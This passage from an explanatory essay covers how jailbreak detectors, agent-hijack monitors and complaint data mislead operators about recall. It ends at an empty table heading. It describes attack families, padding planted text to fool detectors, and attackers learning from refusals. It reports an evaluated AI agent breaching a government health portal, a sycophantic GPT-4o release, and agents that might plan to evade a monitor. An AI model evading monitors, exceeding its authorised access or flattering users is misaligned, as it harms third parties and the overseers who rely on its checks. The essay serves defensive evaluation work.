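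Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured this for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to answer requests it would normally refuse. They tested five detectors, each on four chat models and twelve attack families. Four of the detectors read a language model's internal signals, and the fifth looks for improbable text. They set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of harmless instructions, then applied those thresholds to 500 harmless prompts written by real users, from the ToxicChat dataset.

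One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the real prompts, depending on the chat model. With only 200 prompts for setting the threshold, chance alone could have raised the rate to about 9%, but most combinations of detector and model exceeded that too. Small samples don't explain the excess, because MTK raised fewer false alarms when its threshold was set on equally small samples of real prompts. On a second set of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded 5%.

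Resetting the thresholds on real prompts brought false alarms close to 5% again and lowered recall. These are the results for a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity:

| Chat model | False-positive rate on real prompts, Dolly threshold | Average recall, Dolly threshold | Average recall, threshold reset on real prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
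| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

A report that gave the recall from the third column next to a nominal false-positive rate of 5% would mislead an operator, because the detector could not achieve that recall at that rate. Such a report can also understate recall. The detector HiddenDetect flagged only 2.6% of real prompts on Mistral, so resetting its threshold raised its average recall, though only from 3.7% to 9.4%.

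These averages weight all twelve families equally and hide large differences between them. With the reset threshold, MTK on Llama-3 had an average recall of 74.2%, but it caught 95.6% of AutoDAN attacks and only 0.2% of SAA attacks. SAA adds a fixed template and a string of characters to a request. Even if real attackers used only these twelve families, overall recall could be anywhere from 0.2% to 95.6%, depending on how often they used each one.

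This was not apparent from the area under the ROC curve, which was 0.918 for SAA on Llama-3. On Llama-2 the area was 0.942, but recall on SAA was 11.4% at a false-positive rate of 5.4%. A slightly lower threshold, with a false-positive rate of 7.6%, would have caught every SAA prompt. The prompts probably score so alike because they share a template, so a small change in the threshold catches or misses almost all of them. At a stricter target of 1% false positives, none of the four detectors that read internal signals averaged more than 41.6% recall on any model.

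A detector's configuration includes any examples it compares new items with. MTK stores 1,600 such examples, half of them malicious. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious ones with prompts shaped like SAA attacks and set the threshold again. On Llama-3, recall on SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall on the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered recall on SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and average recall on the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. An operator who updates such a detector to catch a new attack should measure recall on all the old families again.

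The chat models in this study are small and fairly old, and two of the detectors were partly adaptations, so the exact figures may not hold for current systems. The low recalls are more worrying because the attackers used published prompts, which the defenders could have known about, and did not adapt to the detector.

### Longer inputs and unfamiliar tools

A detector can miss a harmful passage in a long input even if it catches the same passage in a short one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short inputs did not generalise well to long ones. Training on long inputs was possible, but cost over ten times as much for similar results.

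A probe that catches a harmful passage in a short prompt can miss the same passage in a long one. A basic probe scores each token (a word or piece of a word) and averages the scores. Suppose tokens in a harmful passage score 4, all others score −1, and the probe flags any prompt whose average is above 0. If a 600-token prompt contains a harmful passage of 200 tokens, the average is about 0.7 and the probe flags it. If the same passage is in a 6,000-token prompt, the average is about −0.8 and the probe clears it.

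Kramár and colleagues designed probes that use the highest-scoring token, or the highest-scoring short stretch of text, instead of an average over the whole prompt. These probes did better on long inputs, though the team concluded that broad generalisation also requires varied training data. A corpus of short prompts would not have revealed the weakness of averaging on long inputs.

Detectors that monitor AI agents face a further change, because agents keep getting new tools. An agent calls tools, such as a mail client or a payment service, and reads what they return. An attacker can hijack the agent by planting instructions in that material, for example in an email. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors that look for signs of hijacking in the record of an agent's tool calls. They trained most of these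 detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic records, and set each threshold to flag 80% of the hijacked records in the training data.

Some or all of the tool names were hidden at test time to simulate new tools. The table compares three detectors: one that uses only general behaviour, such as the number of calls, one that also counts which tools the agent used, and one that uses the sequence of calls.

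| Detector | Area under the ROC curve, all tools known | No tools known | False-positive rate, all tools known | No tools known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Sequence of calls | 0.936 | 0.674 | 5% | 74% |

The ranking of the detectors reversed completely, and the reversal began when roughly half the tools were unknown. This happened mainly because the training data contained no unknown tools, so the detectors' responses to them were arbitrary. Hiding some tool names during training largely solved this for the sequence detector.

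A threshold can fail in a new field even if the detector still ranks records well. Another detector, which converts each step's text into numbers that represent its meaning, had a recall of 79.6% on ordinary test records. When Abbasi and colleagues trained it without any banking records and then tested it on banking, recall fell to 34.5%. The area under the ROC curve was still 0.917, so a different threshold would have caught far more. In other fields, the same detector raised more false alarms instead.

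Length mattered here too, and attackers can control it. In AgentDrift, hijacked records tend to contain shorter tool outputs, and several detectors had learned to rely on this. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted text lowered the recall of the detector that uses behaviour and tool counts from 77.1% to 3.3%, and that of the sequence detector from 68.2% to zero. Abbasi and colleagues did not check whether agents would still follow the longer text, so some padded items may no longer work as attacks.

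### Rare attacks and a second benchmark

Abbasi and colleagues also examined eleven earlier evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test items, and none of the evaluations varied that share. Hijacked sessions are probably much rarer in real use. At a prevalence of 2%, the detector that uses behaviour and tool counts would still catch 77.1% of attacks, but its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each attack it caught.

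Precision also depends on which benign items occur. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign records and 38.7% of AgentDrift's difficult ones, which were designed to resemble attacks. At the same 2% prevalence, its precision would be 11.7% if all benign sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were difficult. An operator who can't handle that many alarms will raise the threshold, and the 77.1% recall figure will no longer apply.

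The most demanding test was on AgentDojo, a separate benchmark with 2,294 recorded runs in which an attack succeeded and 392 with no attack. None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance there. At its original threshold, the detector with tool counts flagged 22.5% of the runs with a successful attack and 22.4% of those with no attack. A classifier that reads the full text of each record was almost perfect on AgentDrift, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.999, but flagged nothing on AgentDojo.

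The text classifier reached 0.996 on AgentDojo when Abbasi and colleagues trained it on other AgentDojo tasks, so AgentDojo is not unusually hard. The classifier had probably learned patterns that came from how each dataset was made. For example, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of AgentDrift's benign training records but in under 5% of the hijacked ones, and at least one of five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of AgentDojo's hijacked runs and in none of the benign ones.

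AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta, did transfer. It uses a language model to judge whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request, and it needed no training on either benchmark. With an open Llama model, it flagged 90.0% of AgentDojo's hijacked runs and 17.3% of the harmless ones, which would give a precision of 9.6% at a prevalence of 2%. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88.3% of the hijacked runs and 3.8% of the harmless ones, which would give a precision of 32% at the same prevalence. But on AgentDrift the Claude version flagged 31.3% of the benign records, so even this monitor's false-positive rate does not carry over. Meta had evaluated the monitor on AgentDojo, so the results there may be somewhat optimistic.

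The two benchmarks differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and labels all at once, so the study can't identify which difference caused the failures. Abbasi and colleagues recommend that anyone who evaluates such a detector should:

* report precision at several realistic prevalences, such as 1% to 10%, as well as the area under the ROC curve
* describe the benign items, and give the false-positive rate for each kind and the recall for each attack pattern
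* report the share of tool calls in the test that use tools known from training, and include a test with many new tools
* fix the threshold without looking at test data and show how it performs on each test set
* include a simple text classifier as a baseline, and vary features that attackers control, such as length
* train and test the detector within the second benchmark too, to distinguish a failure of transfer from a task that the detector can't learn
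* put ready-made monitors through the same tests, using the decision rule they come with.

Recall for each attack pattern is especially useful to an operator, because it can go straight into the attack-mix formula.

### Repeated attempts

Recall is the share of individual attempts a detector catches, but an attacker who fails can try again. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* describes about a thousand hours of testing in which red-teamers collected 309 conversations with unsafe biological content. When OpenAI simulated its monitor's blocking on these conversations, the monitor missed four, a recall of 98.7%. OpenAI says the simulation did not include attackers who try a new approach after being blocked, and that it relies on additional human monitoring for those.

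If every attempt has the same chance r of being caught, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets through is

1 − rᵏ.

With r = 98.7% and k = 50, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 48%. This result is sensitive to small errors in r. The 95% Wilson interval for 305 out of 309 runs from 96.7% to 99.5%, and over that interval the chance of a success falls from 81% to 22%. The interval is too narrow if several conversations used the same trick.

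OpenAI did not test whether attempts are independent, and there are reasons to expect errors in both directions. Someone who sends the same request again will usually get the same verdict from the monitor, so sending 50 copies may give them little more chance of success than sending one. Attackers also differ in skill. If 90% of them have a 0.1% chance of success per attempt and 10% have a 12.1% chance, the average is still 1.3%, but a few people account for most successes, and a randomly chosen attacker has only a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Such differences always make the formula that assumes independence overstate a randomly chosen attacker's chance of success.

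Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who works out from each refusal what triggers the monitor becomes more likely to succeed with every attempt. If the chance of success starts at 1.3% and rises by 0.1 percentage points each time, it reaches 6.2% on the fiftieth attempt.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one success in 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every attempt gets the same verdict | 1.3% |
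| Attackers differ in skill but do not learn | 14% |
| Attempts are independent | 48% |
| Attackers learn a little from each attempt | 85% |

Studies generally find that defences which do well on fixed test cases often fail against attackers who keep adjusting their attack. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of such attackers. The last row of the table is therefore probably the most realistic for a determined attacker.

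Other parts of a system can make success less likely. In OpenAI's 309 conversations, the model had already produced unsafe content. If only one request in five does that, 50 independent requests have a 12% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer past the monitor. An attacker may also need more than one success. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent assumes that someone would have to probe the model for weeks or months to cause severe harm. Even if all 50 independent attempts produce unsafe content, an attacker who needs three unsafe answers has a 2.7% chance of getting them past the monitor.

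Repeated attempts also give the operator more chances to notice the attacker. If the operator bans an account after five blocked attempts, the chance that one succeeds before the ban is 1 − 0.987⁵, or 6.3%. Opening ten accounts would bring the chance of at least one success back to 48% or slightly more. OpenAI names the use of several accounts as a weakness attackers might exploit, and says it takes measures against banned users who return. An operator facing persistent attackers needs to know how many successes they get before a ban, which recall on single items doesn't measure.

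### Planting known cases in live operation

An operator can check for several of these problems at once by slipping known cases into real traffic. Airports do this with baggage screeners. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a system that adds stored images of guns, knives or bombs to some of the X-ray images that screeners inspect. Real threats are so rare that, without it, screeners would get little practice and nobody could tell how many threats they miss. Many countries require the system, and airports also use it to identify screeners who detect too few threats.

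The same method works for software. The operator sends labelled cases through the live system by the same route as users' items and counts how many the detector flags. This tests the threshold, configuration and routing in use. Planted questions could therefore have reached the misconfigured servers that degraded Claude in 2025.

Running the same cases in the laboratory and in live operation helps locate a fault. Suppose a detector catches 360 of 400 cases in the laboratory and 300 of the same 400 when they arrive among real traffic. The attack mix and difficulty are identical, so the fall from 90% to 75% must come from something in the live system, such as a different threshold or extra text around each case.

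OpenAI ran a related test of its procedure for banning users, sending two days of red-team traffic for ChatGPT agent through it. The procedure queued every tester active in that period for human review, and staff banned their accounts. This is good evidence that the procedure flags people who make many attempts in two days, but not that it would flag someone who makes a few careful attempts over several months.

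Planted cases have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that some projected images contain visible flaws or show implausible situations, which could make the system less effective. A screener might spot the flaw instead of the weapon, and a software detector might recognise a planted request by its format or by the account that sent it. Measured recall would then be too high. Projected images are also meant to keep screeners alert, so screeners may detect more with the system running than without it. Planted cases could also make a human reviewer who checks a software detector's alarms more alert.

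If the detector misses a planted request for dangerous information, the request could produce a real answer, which the operator has to intercept before anyone receives it. The operator must also keep planted items out of training data and statistics about real use.

Even realistic planted cases come from a library that somebody assembled, so the attack mix and the share of untested families remain unknown.

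## Why an absence of complaints says little about missed cases

An operator needs evidence from real use to learn which cases people send. Complaints are the easiest such evidence to collect, because users provide them unprompted. When none arrive, the operator can reasonably conclude that the detector misses very little only if a missed case would probably have led to a complaint.

### From a missed case to a complaint

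The *reporting probability*, r, is the chance that a missed case leads to a complaint that reaches the detector's operator within the observation period. This takes five steps, and r is the product of their chances, where each chance applies only to cases that got past the previous step. The figures below are invented.

| Step | Chance | Share of missed cases remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The case causes harm | 50% | 50% |
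| Someone notices the harm | 40% | 20% |
| That person traces it to the missed case | 25% | 5% |
| They are willing and able to report it | 25% | 1.25% |
| The report reaches the operator in time | 80% | 1% |

Only one missed case in a hundred leads to a complaint, even though none of the five chances is very small. If any of them is zero, r is zero. For example, an easier complaint form won't produce any complaints if nobody notices the harm.

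Medicine has good evidence on these steps, because many countries let doctors, pharmacists and patients report suspected side effects of drugs to a public authority. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives* describes a survey of 132 health professionals. Of the 55 who had never reported a reaction, 43 said they would have done so if they had noticed one. These 43 seem to have filed no reports because they had not noticed any reactions. But they may have overestimated how reliably they would report, since only 39 of the 77 who had reported at least one reaction said they always reported the ones they noticed.

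Even experts have difficulty tracing harm to its cause. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* describes a trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide in which the investigators did not know which patients were taking the drug. They attributed five deaths to the treatment, but three of those patients had been taking a placebo. Someone whose computer behaves strangely has much less information, and may never connect the problem with a file that a malware scanner cleared weeks earlier.

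Even people who recognise a reaction often don't report it. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies of the reasons. Lack of knowledge, including the belief that only serious or unexpected reactions are worth reporting, came up in 56. Lack of time or motivation came up in 55, fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion in 29, and not having the form to hand in 22. These are counts of studies, not people, so we can't use them for the chances in the table above.

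Patients have similar reasons for not reporting, and some think reporting is the doctor's job. Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023), in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*, found three studies linking education to reporting, and in all three, more educated patients were more likely to report. If the same is true of a detector's users, an operator who relies on complaints will hear more about some people's problems than about others'.

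### Late complaints and complaints that never come

Complaints are *censored data*, in which an event can happen without anyone recording it. A blank in the complaints log may mean that no case was missed, that someone will complain later about a missed case, or that a case was missed and no one will ever complain. An operator can correct for late complaints, but not for missed cases that no one ever reports.

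Suppose 20% of missed cases eventually lead to a complaint, and half of those complaints arrive within 30 days. Thirty days after a miss, r is 10%. If the misses occurred evenly over the past 30 days, r is lower because the latest ones have had little time to cause a complaint. It is about 5.6% if each outstanding complaint has the same chance of arriving each day.

The operator can estimate the delay from older complaints and scale up the recent count to correct for it. The corrected count estimates how many missed cases will ever lead to a complaint, but these are only 20% of all missed cases. The other 80% never appear in the log, however long the operator waits.

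A breach of an Australian government website in 2026 involved both problems. On 19 June, Australian time, an AI agent that OpenAI was evaluating accessed non-public statistics without authorisation on a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not notice. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that the prime minister said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

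OpenAI did not know either until August. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company found the breach while reviewing past training incidents, after it emerged that its agents had hacked another technology firm, Hugging Face. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, the company emailed a Services Australia address for security tip-offs from the public. Staff first looked at the message almost 36 hours later.

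At the end of July, six weeks after the breach, neither OpenAI nor Services Australia had heard about it from the other. OpenAI's report reached the agency after 83 days. The agency had not noticed the breach, so OpenAI might never have received a complaint. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches. Until a review like that is complete, the absence of complaints from other organisations is weak evidence that there were no other breaches.

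### Why reporting depends on the kind of case

Reporting probabilities vary widely, even within one reporting system. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a review by Hazell and Shakir, covers 37 studies from 12 countries. The researchers searched intensively for drug reactions and compared what they found with the reports the authorities had received. The median unreported share was 94%, so r was about 6%. In the middle half of the studies, the unreported share ranged from 82% to 98%. In the 19 studies that examined particular serious reactions, the median was 85%, so r was still only about 15%. Even these values of r may be too high, because an intensive search also misses some reactions, presumably including many that people are unlikely to report.

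*Empirical estimation of under-reporting in the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2017) compares the number of drug reactions reported to the American regulator with the number expected from how widely people used each drug. For statins, which lower cholesterol, the reported share ranged from about 0.01% to 44%, depending on the reaction. For some other drugs it exceeded 100%, which shows how rough the expected numbers are. But only huge errors in those numbers could explain the whole range for statins, where the highest share is about 4,400 times the lowest.

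Severe harm does not guarantee a report. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which large areas of skin detach. Only 4% of these episodes reached the national reporting programme. At a single Australian centre, by contrast, staff had reported the cases of 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs. Nobody could have overlooked the harm in either country, so the difference probably arose between noticing the harm and reporting it. A centre that studies its own reporting may also be more diligent than most.

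In all these examples, the patient would rather not have had the reaction, but when the user benefits from a miss, r is close to zero. Someone who gets forbidden instructions from a chatbot will not complain that the filter failed, nor will a student whose copied essay passes a plagiarism check. Other people may be harmed later, but they rarely know that a detector was involved.

User reports on social media have a similar limitation. At the image-sharing company Pinterest, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) label a sample of the content people saw to estimate what share of each day's views goes to content that breaks a given rule (*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). Across the company's rules, this share correlates only weakly with the number of user reports that Pinterest confirms. They point out that people under-report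 many harms, and that some users do not report content they were looking for.

If every rule-breaking item were equally likely to be reported, the two measures should rise and fall together. A weak correlation suggests that the chance of a report varies, although random variation in small numbers of reports would also weaken the correlation. Dobi and colleagues note that rare categories produce too few reports for reliable monitoring. Pinterest keeps the actual levels for sensitive rules confidential, so outsiders cannot use them to calculate r.

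Users may also not complain about a fault because they like it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had first given the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests before release tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI relied on the users' reactions.

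Those reactions were a poor check for two reasons. People often enjoy agreement, so users the model flattered had little reason to complain. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the signals for training the update. The check was therefore not held out, in the sense used for test corpora, because ratings of the same kind helped both to train the model and to evaluate it. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

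User feedback was still of some use. It was among the signals that OpenAI monitored in the two days after the full release, and by the end of that time the problem was clear. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release. The lack of bad reactions in the small trial had misled the company.

### What silence is worth

If m missed cases each have the same chance r of leading to a complaint, independently of one another, the chance of no complaint at all is

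(1 − r)ᵐ.

The detector in the first section missed 200 cases. If r is 1%, the chance that nobody complains is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. If r is 0.1%, the chance is 82%.

Silence is strong evidence that there are no missed cases only if it would be much less likely when there are some. With no missed cases, silence is certain, apart from mistaken complaints. With 200 missed cases and an r of 0.1%, the probability of silence is still 82%, so silence is only about 1.2 times (1 ÷ 0.82) as likely with no missed cases as with 200. An operator who had thought the two equally likely should now put the chance of no missed cases at 55%.

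The next table also gives the largest number of missed cases for which there is still at least a 5% chance of no complaints, and the recall that would result if the detector had flagged 800 cases.

| Reporting probability | Chance of silence with 200 missed cases | Silence favours "no misses" over "200 misses" by | Largest number of misses compatible with silence | Recall with that many misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
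| 0.1% | 82% | 1.2 to 1 | 2,994 | 21% |
| 1% | 13% | 7.5 to 1 | 298 | 73% |
| 6% | 0.0004% | over 200,000 to 1 | 48 | 94% |

The last row uses the median rate from Hazell and Shakir's review. At that rate, an absence of complaints would practically rule out 200 missed cases. But many patients who have drug reactions are under the care of people trained in side effects, and there is an official place to report the reactions. Few detectors have users in that position. At the lowest rate for statins, 0.01%, there would be a 98% chance of receiving no complaints about 200 missed cases.

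The calculation also assumes that complaints are independent. Suppose the 200 missed cases affect 20 users, ten each, and each user has a 1% chance of reporting all ten and otherwise reports none. The average r is still 1%, but the chance of receiving no complaints is now 0.99²⁰, or 82%, because only 20 people might complain.

The value of r can also vary between kinds of case. If half of the missed cases have an r of 2% and the other half have an r of zero, the average is again 1% and the chance of silence is about 13%. But silence is then evidence only about the first half, because the detector could miss another 10,000 cases of the second kind without changing the chance of a complaint.

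Operators seldom know r, the chance that a missed case is reported. Suppose an operator considers 1% and 0.1% equally likely. If the detector has missed 200 cases, the chance of no complaints is 48%, and their absence raises the probability that r is 0.1% from 50% to 86%. The absence of complaints would then mostly be evidence that users rarely report missed cases, but the operator has no way to distinguish this from a detector that misses little.

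### When silence is informative

An absence of complaints is good evidence that a detector misses few cases when r is high and the operator has measured it without relying on complaints. A bank's fraud detector comes close to meeting the first condition. Customers who check their statements can spot a payment they did not make. They stand to lose money, and they know whom to call.

To measure r, the bank could phone a random sample of customers and go through their recent payments with them. Suppose the calls turn up 50 fraudulent payments that the detector had cleared, 30 of which the customers had already reported. That gives an r of 60%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 46% to 72%. If the bank then receives no complaints about a group of customers, it can be fairly confident that the detector missed at most three frauds in that group, or at most four if r is 46%.

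This holds only for payments like those in the sample, and only once customers have had as long to report them as they had for the sample. People are more likely to overlook a $2 charge than a $2,000 one, so the bank should measure r separately for small payments. Customer complaints don't help the bank find what its money-laundering detector misses, because customers who launder money have no reason to report themselves.

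An operator could also measure r by planting some harmless faults, letting them reach users, and counting the complaints. A software company might do this with a spelling mistake, but hardly with anything dangerous, and people probably report harmless and dangerous faults at different rates.

### Recall among reported cases

When complaints do arrive, an operator can easily check what share of the user-reported cases the detector had also flagged, but this share is usually higher than the share of all cases that the detector catches.

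Suppose there are 1,000 cases. Half are conspicuous, and the detector catches 95% of these while users report 10%. The other half are inconspicuous, and the detector catches 65% while users report 0.2%. The detector flags items for later review without blocking them, so users can report both caught and missed cases. Within each half, users are equally likely to report a caught case and a missed one. The expected numbers are as follows.

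| Kind of case | Cases | Flagged | Reported | Reported and flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 500 | 475 | 50 | 47.5 |
| Inconspicuous | 500 | 325 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 51 | 48.15 |

True recall is 80%, but recall among reported cases is 48.15 ÷ 51, or about 94%. Nearly all the reports concern conspicuous cases, which the detector is good at catching. Collecting more reports does not reduce this overestimate. With ten times as many cases, there would be about 510 reports, and recall among them would still be about 94%.

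In general, if true recall is R, users report a share a of the cases that the detector caught and a share b of the cases that it missed, then recall among reported cases is

R × a ÷ [R × a + (1 − R) × b].

This equals R only if a and b are the same. In the example, users report 6.0% of the caught cases and 1.4% of the missed ones, because whatever makes a case easy for the detector to spot also makes it easy for people to spot.

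OpenAI uses a language model to monitor its internal coding agents for misbehaviour, and has compared the monitor's flags with employee reports. The company reported that the monitor flagged everything employees had reported on their own, as well as other behaviour, so its recall among reported cases was 100%. One reader objected that employee reports are a low bar, and asked how OpenAI tests the monitor on behaviour designed to evade it. The OpenAI researcher who had announced the work replied that an agent would first have to come up with a plan to evade the monitor. He expected the monitor to notice this for now, because the company's current models seem to reveal a good deal in their written reasoning. He added that testing against deliberate evasion was a high priority.

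The reply is reasonable for deliberate evasion by current models, but it does not cover ordinary mistakes that neither the employees nor the monitor recognised as misbehaviour. The monitor also flagged cases that employees had missed or not reported, so the employees' reports were incomplete.

### Capture-recapture

A method from ecology seems able to estimate how many cases nobody has found. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, researchers catch some, mark them, put them back, and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

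Statisticians call this capture-recapture estimation, and also use it for human populations they can observe only in part. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) applies a related method to document review, estimating the number of relevant documents so that reviewers know when to stop reading.

For a detector, the flagged cases can serve as the first catch and the reported cases as the second. If the detector flags n₁ cases, users report n₂, and m cases are on both lists, the estimated total is

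n₁ × n₂ ÷ m.

With 800 flagged cases, 50 reported cases and 40 on both lists, the estimate is 1,000 cases, of which the detector missed 200.

The method assumes that the two lists are independent, so that users are as likely to report a case that the detector caught as one that it missed. The conspicuous and inconspicuous cases above violate this assumption. For those cases, the estimate is 800 × 51 ÷ 48.15, or about 847 cases, which would mean 47 missed cases instead of 200. Dividing the 800 flagged cases by 847 gives a recall of 94% again, because n₁ divided by the estimated total always equals m ÷ n₂, which is recall among reported cases. With these two lists, capture-recapture is therefore the same calculation in a different form and has the same bias.

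The bias can also go the other way. Many detectors block or remove what they flag, so users see few of those cases. Suppose the detector again catches 800 of 1,000 cases, and users report 1% of the caught cases and 5% of the missed ones. Users then report 8 caught cases and 10 missed ones. The estimated total is 800 × 18 ÷ 8, or 1,800 cases, and estimated recall is 44% when the true figure is 80%. If the detector blocks every case it catches before anyone sees it, the lists do not overlap and the formula divides by zero.

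An evaluator can try to restore independence by making a separate estimate for each kind of case. In the conspicuous half, 475 × 50 ÷ 47.5 gives the correct total of 500. The inconspicuous half has only one report. If the detector flagged that case, the estimate is 325 cases, which would mean the detector missed none. If it did not, there is no overlap and the formula gives no answer. Separate estimates therefore fail in the half where the detector misses most, because that half has too few reports.

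Using more than two sources helps somewhat. Chao's estimator, which Bron and colleagues adapt, is based on how many cases only one source found (f₁) and how many exactly two found (f₂). In its simplest form, it estimates the number that no source found as f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂). If 60 cases turned up once and 30 turned up twice, the estimate is 60 missed cases. The reasoning is that if many cases turned up only once, there are probably others that every source missed.

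Statisticians generally treat this figure as a lower limit, because it comes out too low when some cases are much harder to find than others. It also comes out too low when the sources share a blind spot. Bron and colleagues report good results in simulations on several document collections, where they could check the estimate against known labels. Their sources are models that can all examine every document. A detector and its users can't all examine every item, and a case that benefits the user may have no chance of appearing on the second list.

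### What complaints are good for

Complaints give a minimum number of missed cases. Suppose a detector flagged 800 cases, users reported 12 different cases it had cleared, and the operator confirmed that all 12 were misses. Recall is then at most 800 ÷ 812, or 98.5%. This refutes a claim of 99.5% recall but doesn't show how far below 98.5% the true figure is. Dividing 12 by r, the share of missed cases that users report, would give an estimate of the total missed, but that estimate is 1,200 if r is 1% and 120 if r is 10%.

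Changes in the number of complaints are harder to interpret, because r can change too. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* notes that reports in the European database of drug reactions have increased. The increase seems to come mainly from patients and other non-professionals who reported minor reactions after a change in the law. Media attention can also increase reporting, and García-Abeijon and colleagues note that training health professionals does so too, but only temporarily. A sudden rise in complaints is still a good reason to investigate, and Anthropic's investigation of the faults that degraded Claude in 2025 began this way.

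Complaints are most useful for discovering kinds of cases that nobody had thought of. García-Abeijon and colleagues call voluntary reports one of the best ways to detect rare and unexpected drug reactions, even though doctors report few reactions overall. One report can be enough to draw attention to a new problem. If a new attack family leads to 500 missed cases and each has a 1% chance of leading to a complaint (r = 1%), the chance of at least one complaint is over 99%. If r is 0.1%, the chance is still 39%.

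After a complaint reveals a new family, the operator can search the cleared items for similar cases and split them between the development set and the held-out corpus. Complaints will seldom reveal families that benefit the user, so the operator has to look for those among the cleared items.

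## Random samples of cleared items

An operator who labels only the items a detector flagged cannot find any cases it missed. The detector in the first section flagged 10,000 of 1,000,000 items. An operator who labelled only those 10,000 would find 800 cases and calculate recall as 800 ÷ 800, or 100%, whatever the true recall was.

Medical researchers call this *verification bias*, because doctors often verify a diagnosis only in patients who tested positive. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. A biopsy settles whether a man has cancer, but doctors recommend one only if his PSA level is above a threshold. They therefore learn little about cancers in men with lower levels.

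Labelling a few cleared items as well reduces the bias but does not remove it. Cronin and Vickers describe a hypothetical study in which 500 patients have a scan. The scan is abnormal in 100 patients, and 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients who have a biopsy, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But three quarters of the patients with an abnormal scan have a biopsy and only a tenth of the others do, so missed cancers are badly underrepresented.

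### The Begg and Greenes correction

In 1983, Begg and Greenes proposed a simple correction, which scales up each group separately:

1. Divide the cases found among the labelled flagged items by the number of labels there, and multiply by the number of flagged items.
2. Do the same for the cleared items.
3. Divide the first result by the sum of the two.

As a formula, corrected recall is

F × (a ÷ m) ÷ [F × (a ÷ m) + C × (b ÷ n)],

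where F and C are the numbers of flagged and cleared items, m and n are the numbers labelled in each group, and a and b are the cases found among them. For the scan, this gives an estimated 67 cancers among the patients with an abnormal scan and 50 among the rest. Corrected recall is 67 ÷ 117, or 57%, far below the uncorrected 91%.

Suppose the operator of the detector in the first section labels random samples of 1,000 flagged items and 9,900 cleared ones. On average, the operator finds 80 cases among the flagged items and 2 among the cleared ones. Each labelled flagged item represents 10 flagged items, and each labelled cleared item represents 100 cleared ones, so the corrected counts are 800 and 200, which give the true recall of 80%. Without this correction, recall would be 80 ÷ 82, or 98%.

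This result depends on finding exactly two missed cases. The next table shows how often other numbers would occur by chance, and the estimate each would produce if the operator's figures for the flagged items were exactly right.

| Missed cases among 9,900 labelled cleared items | Chance | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
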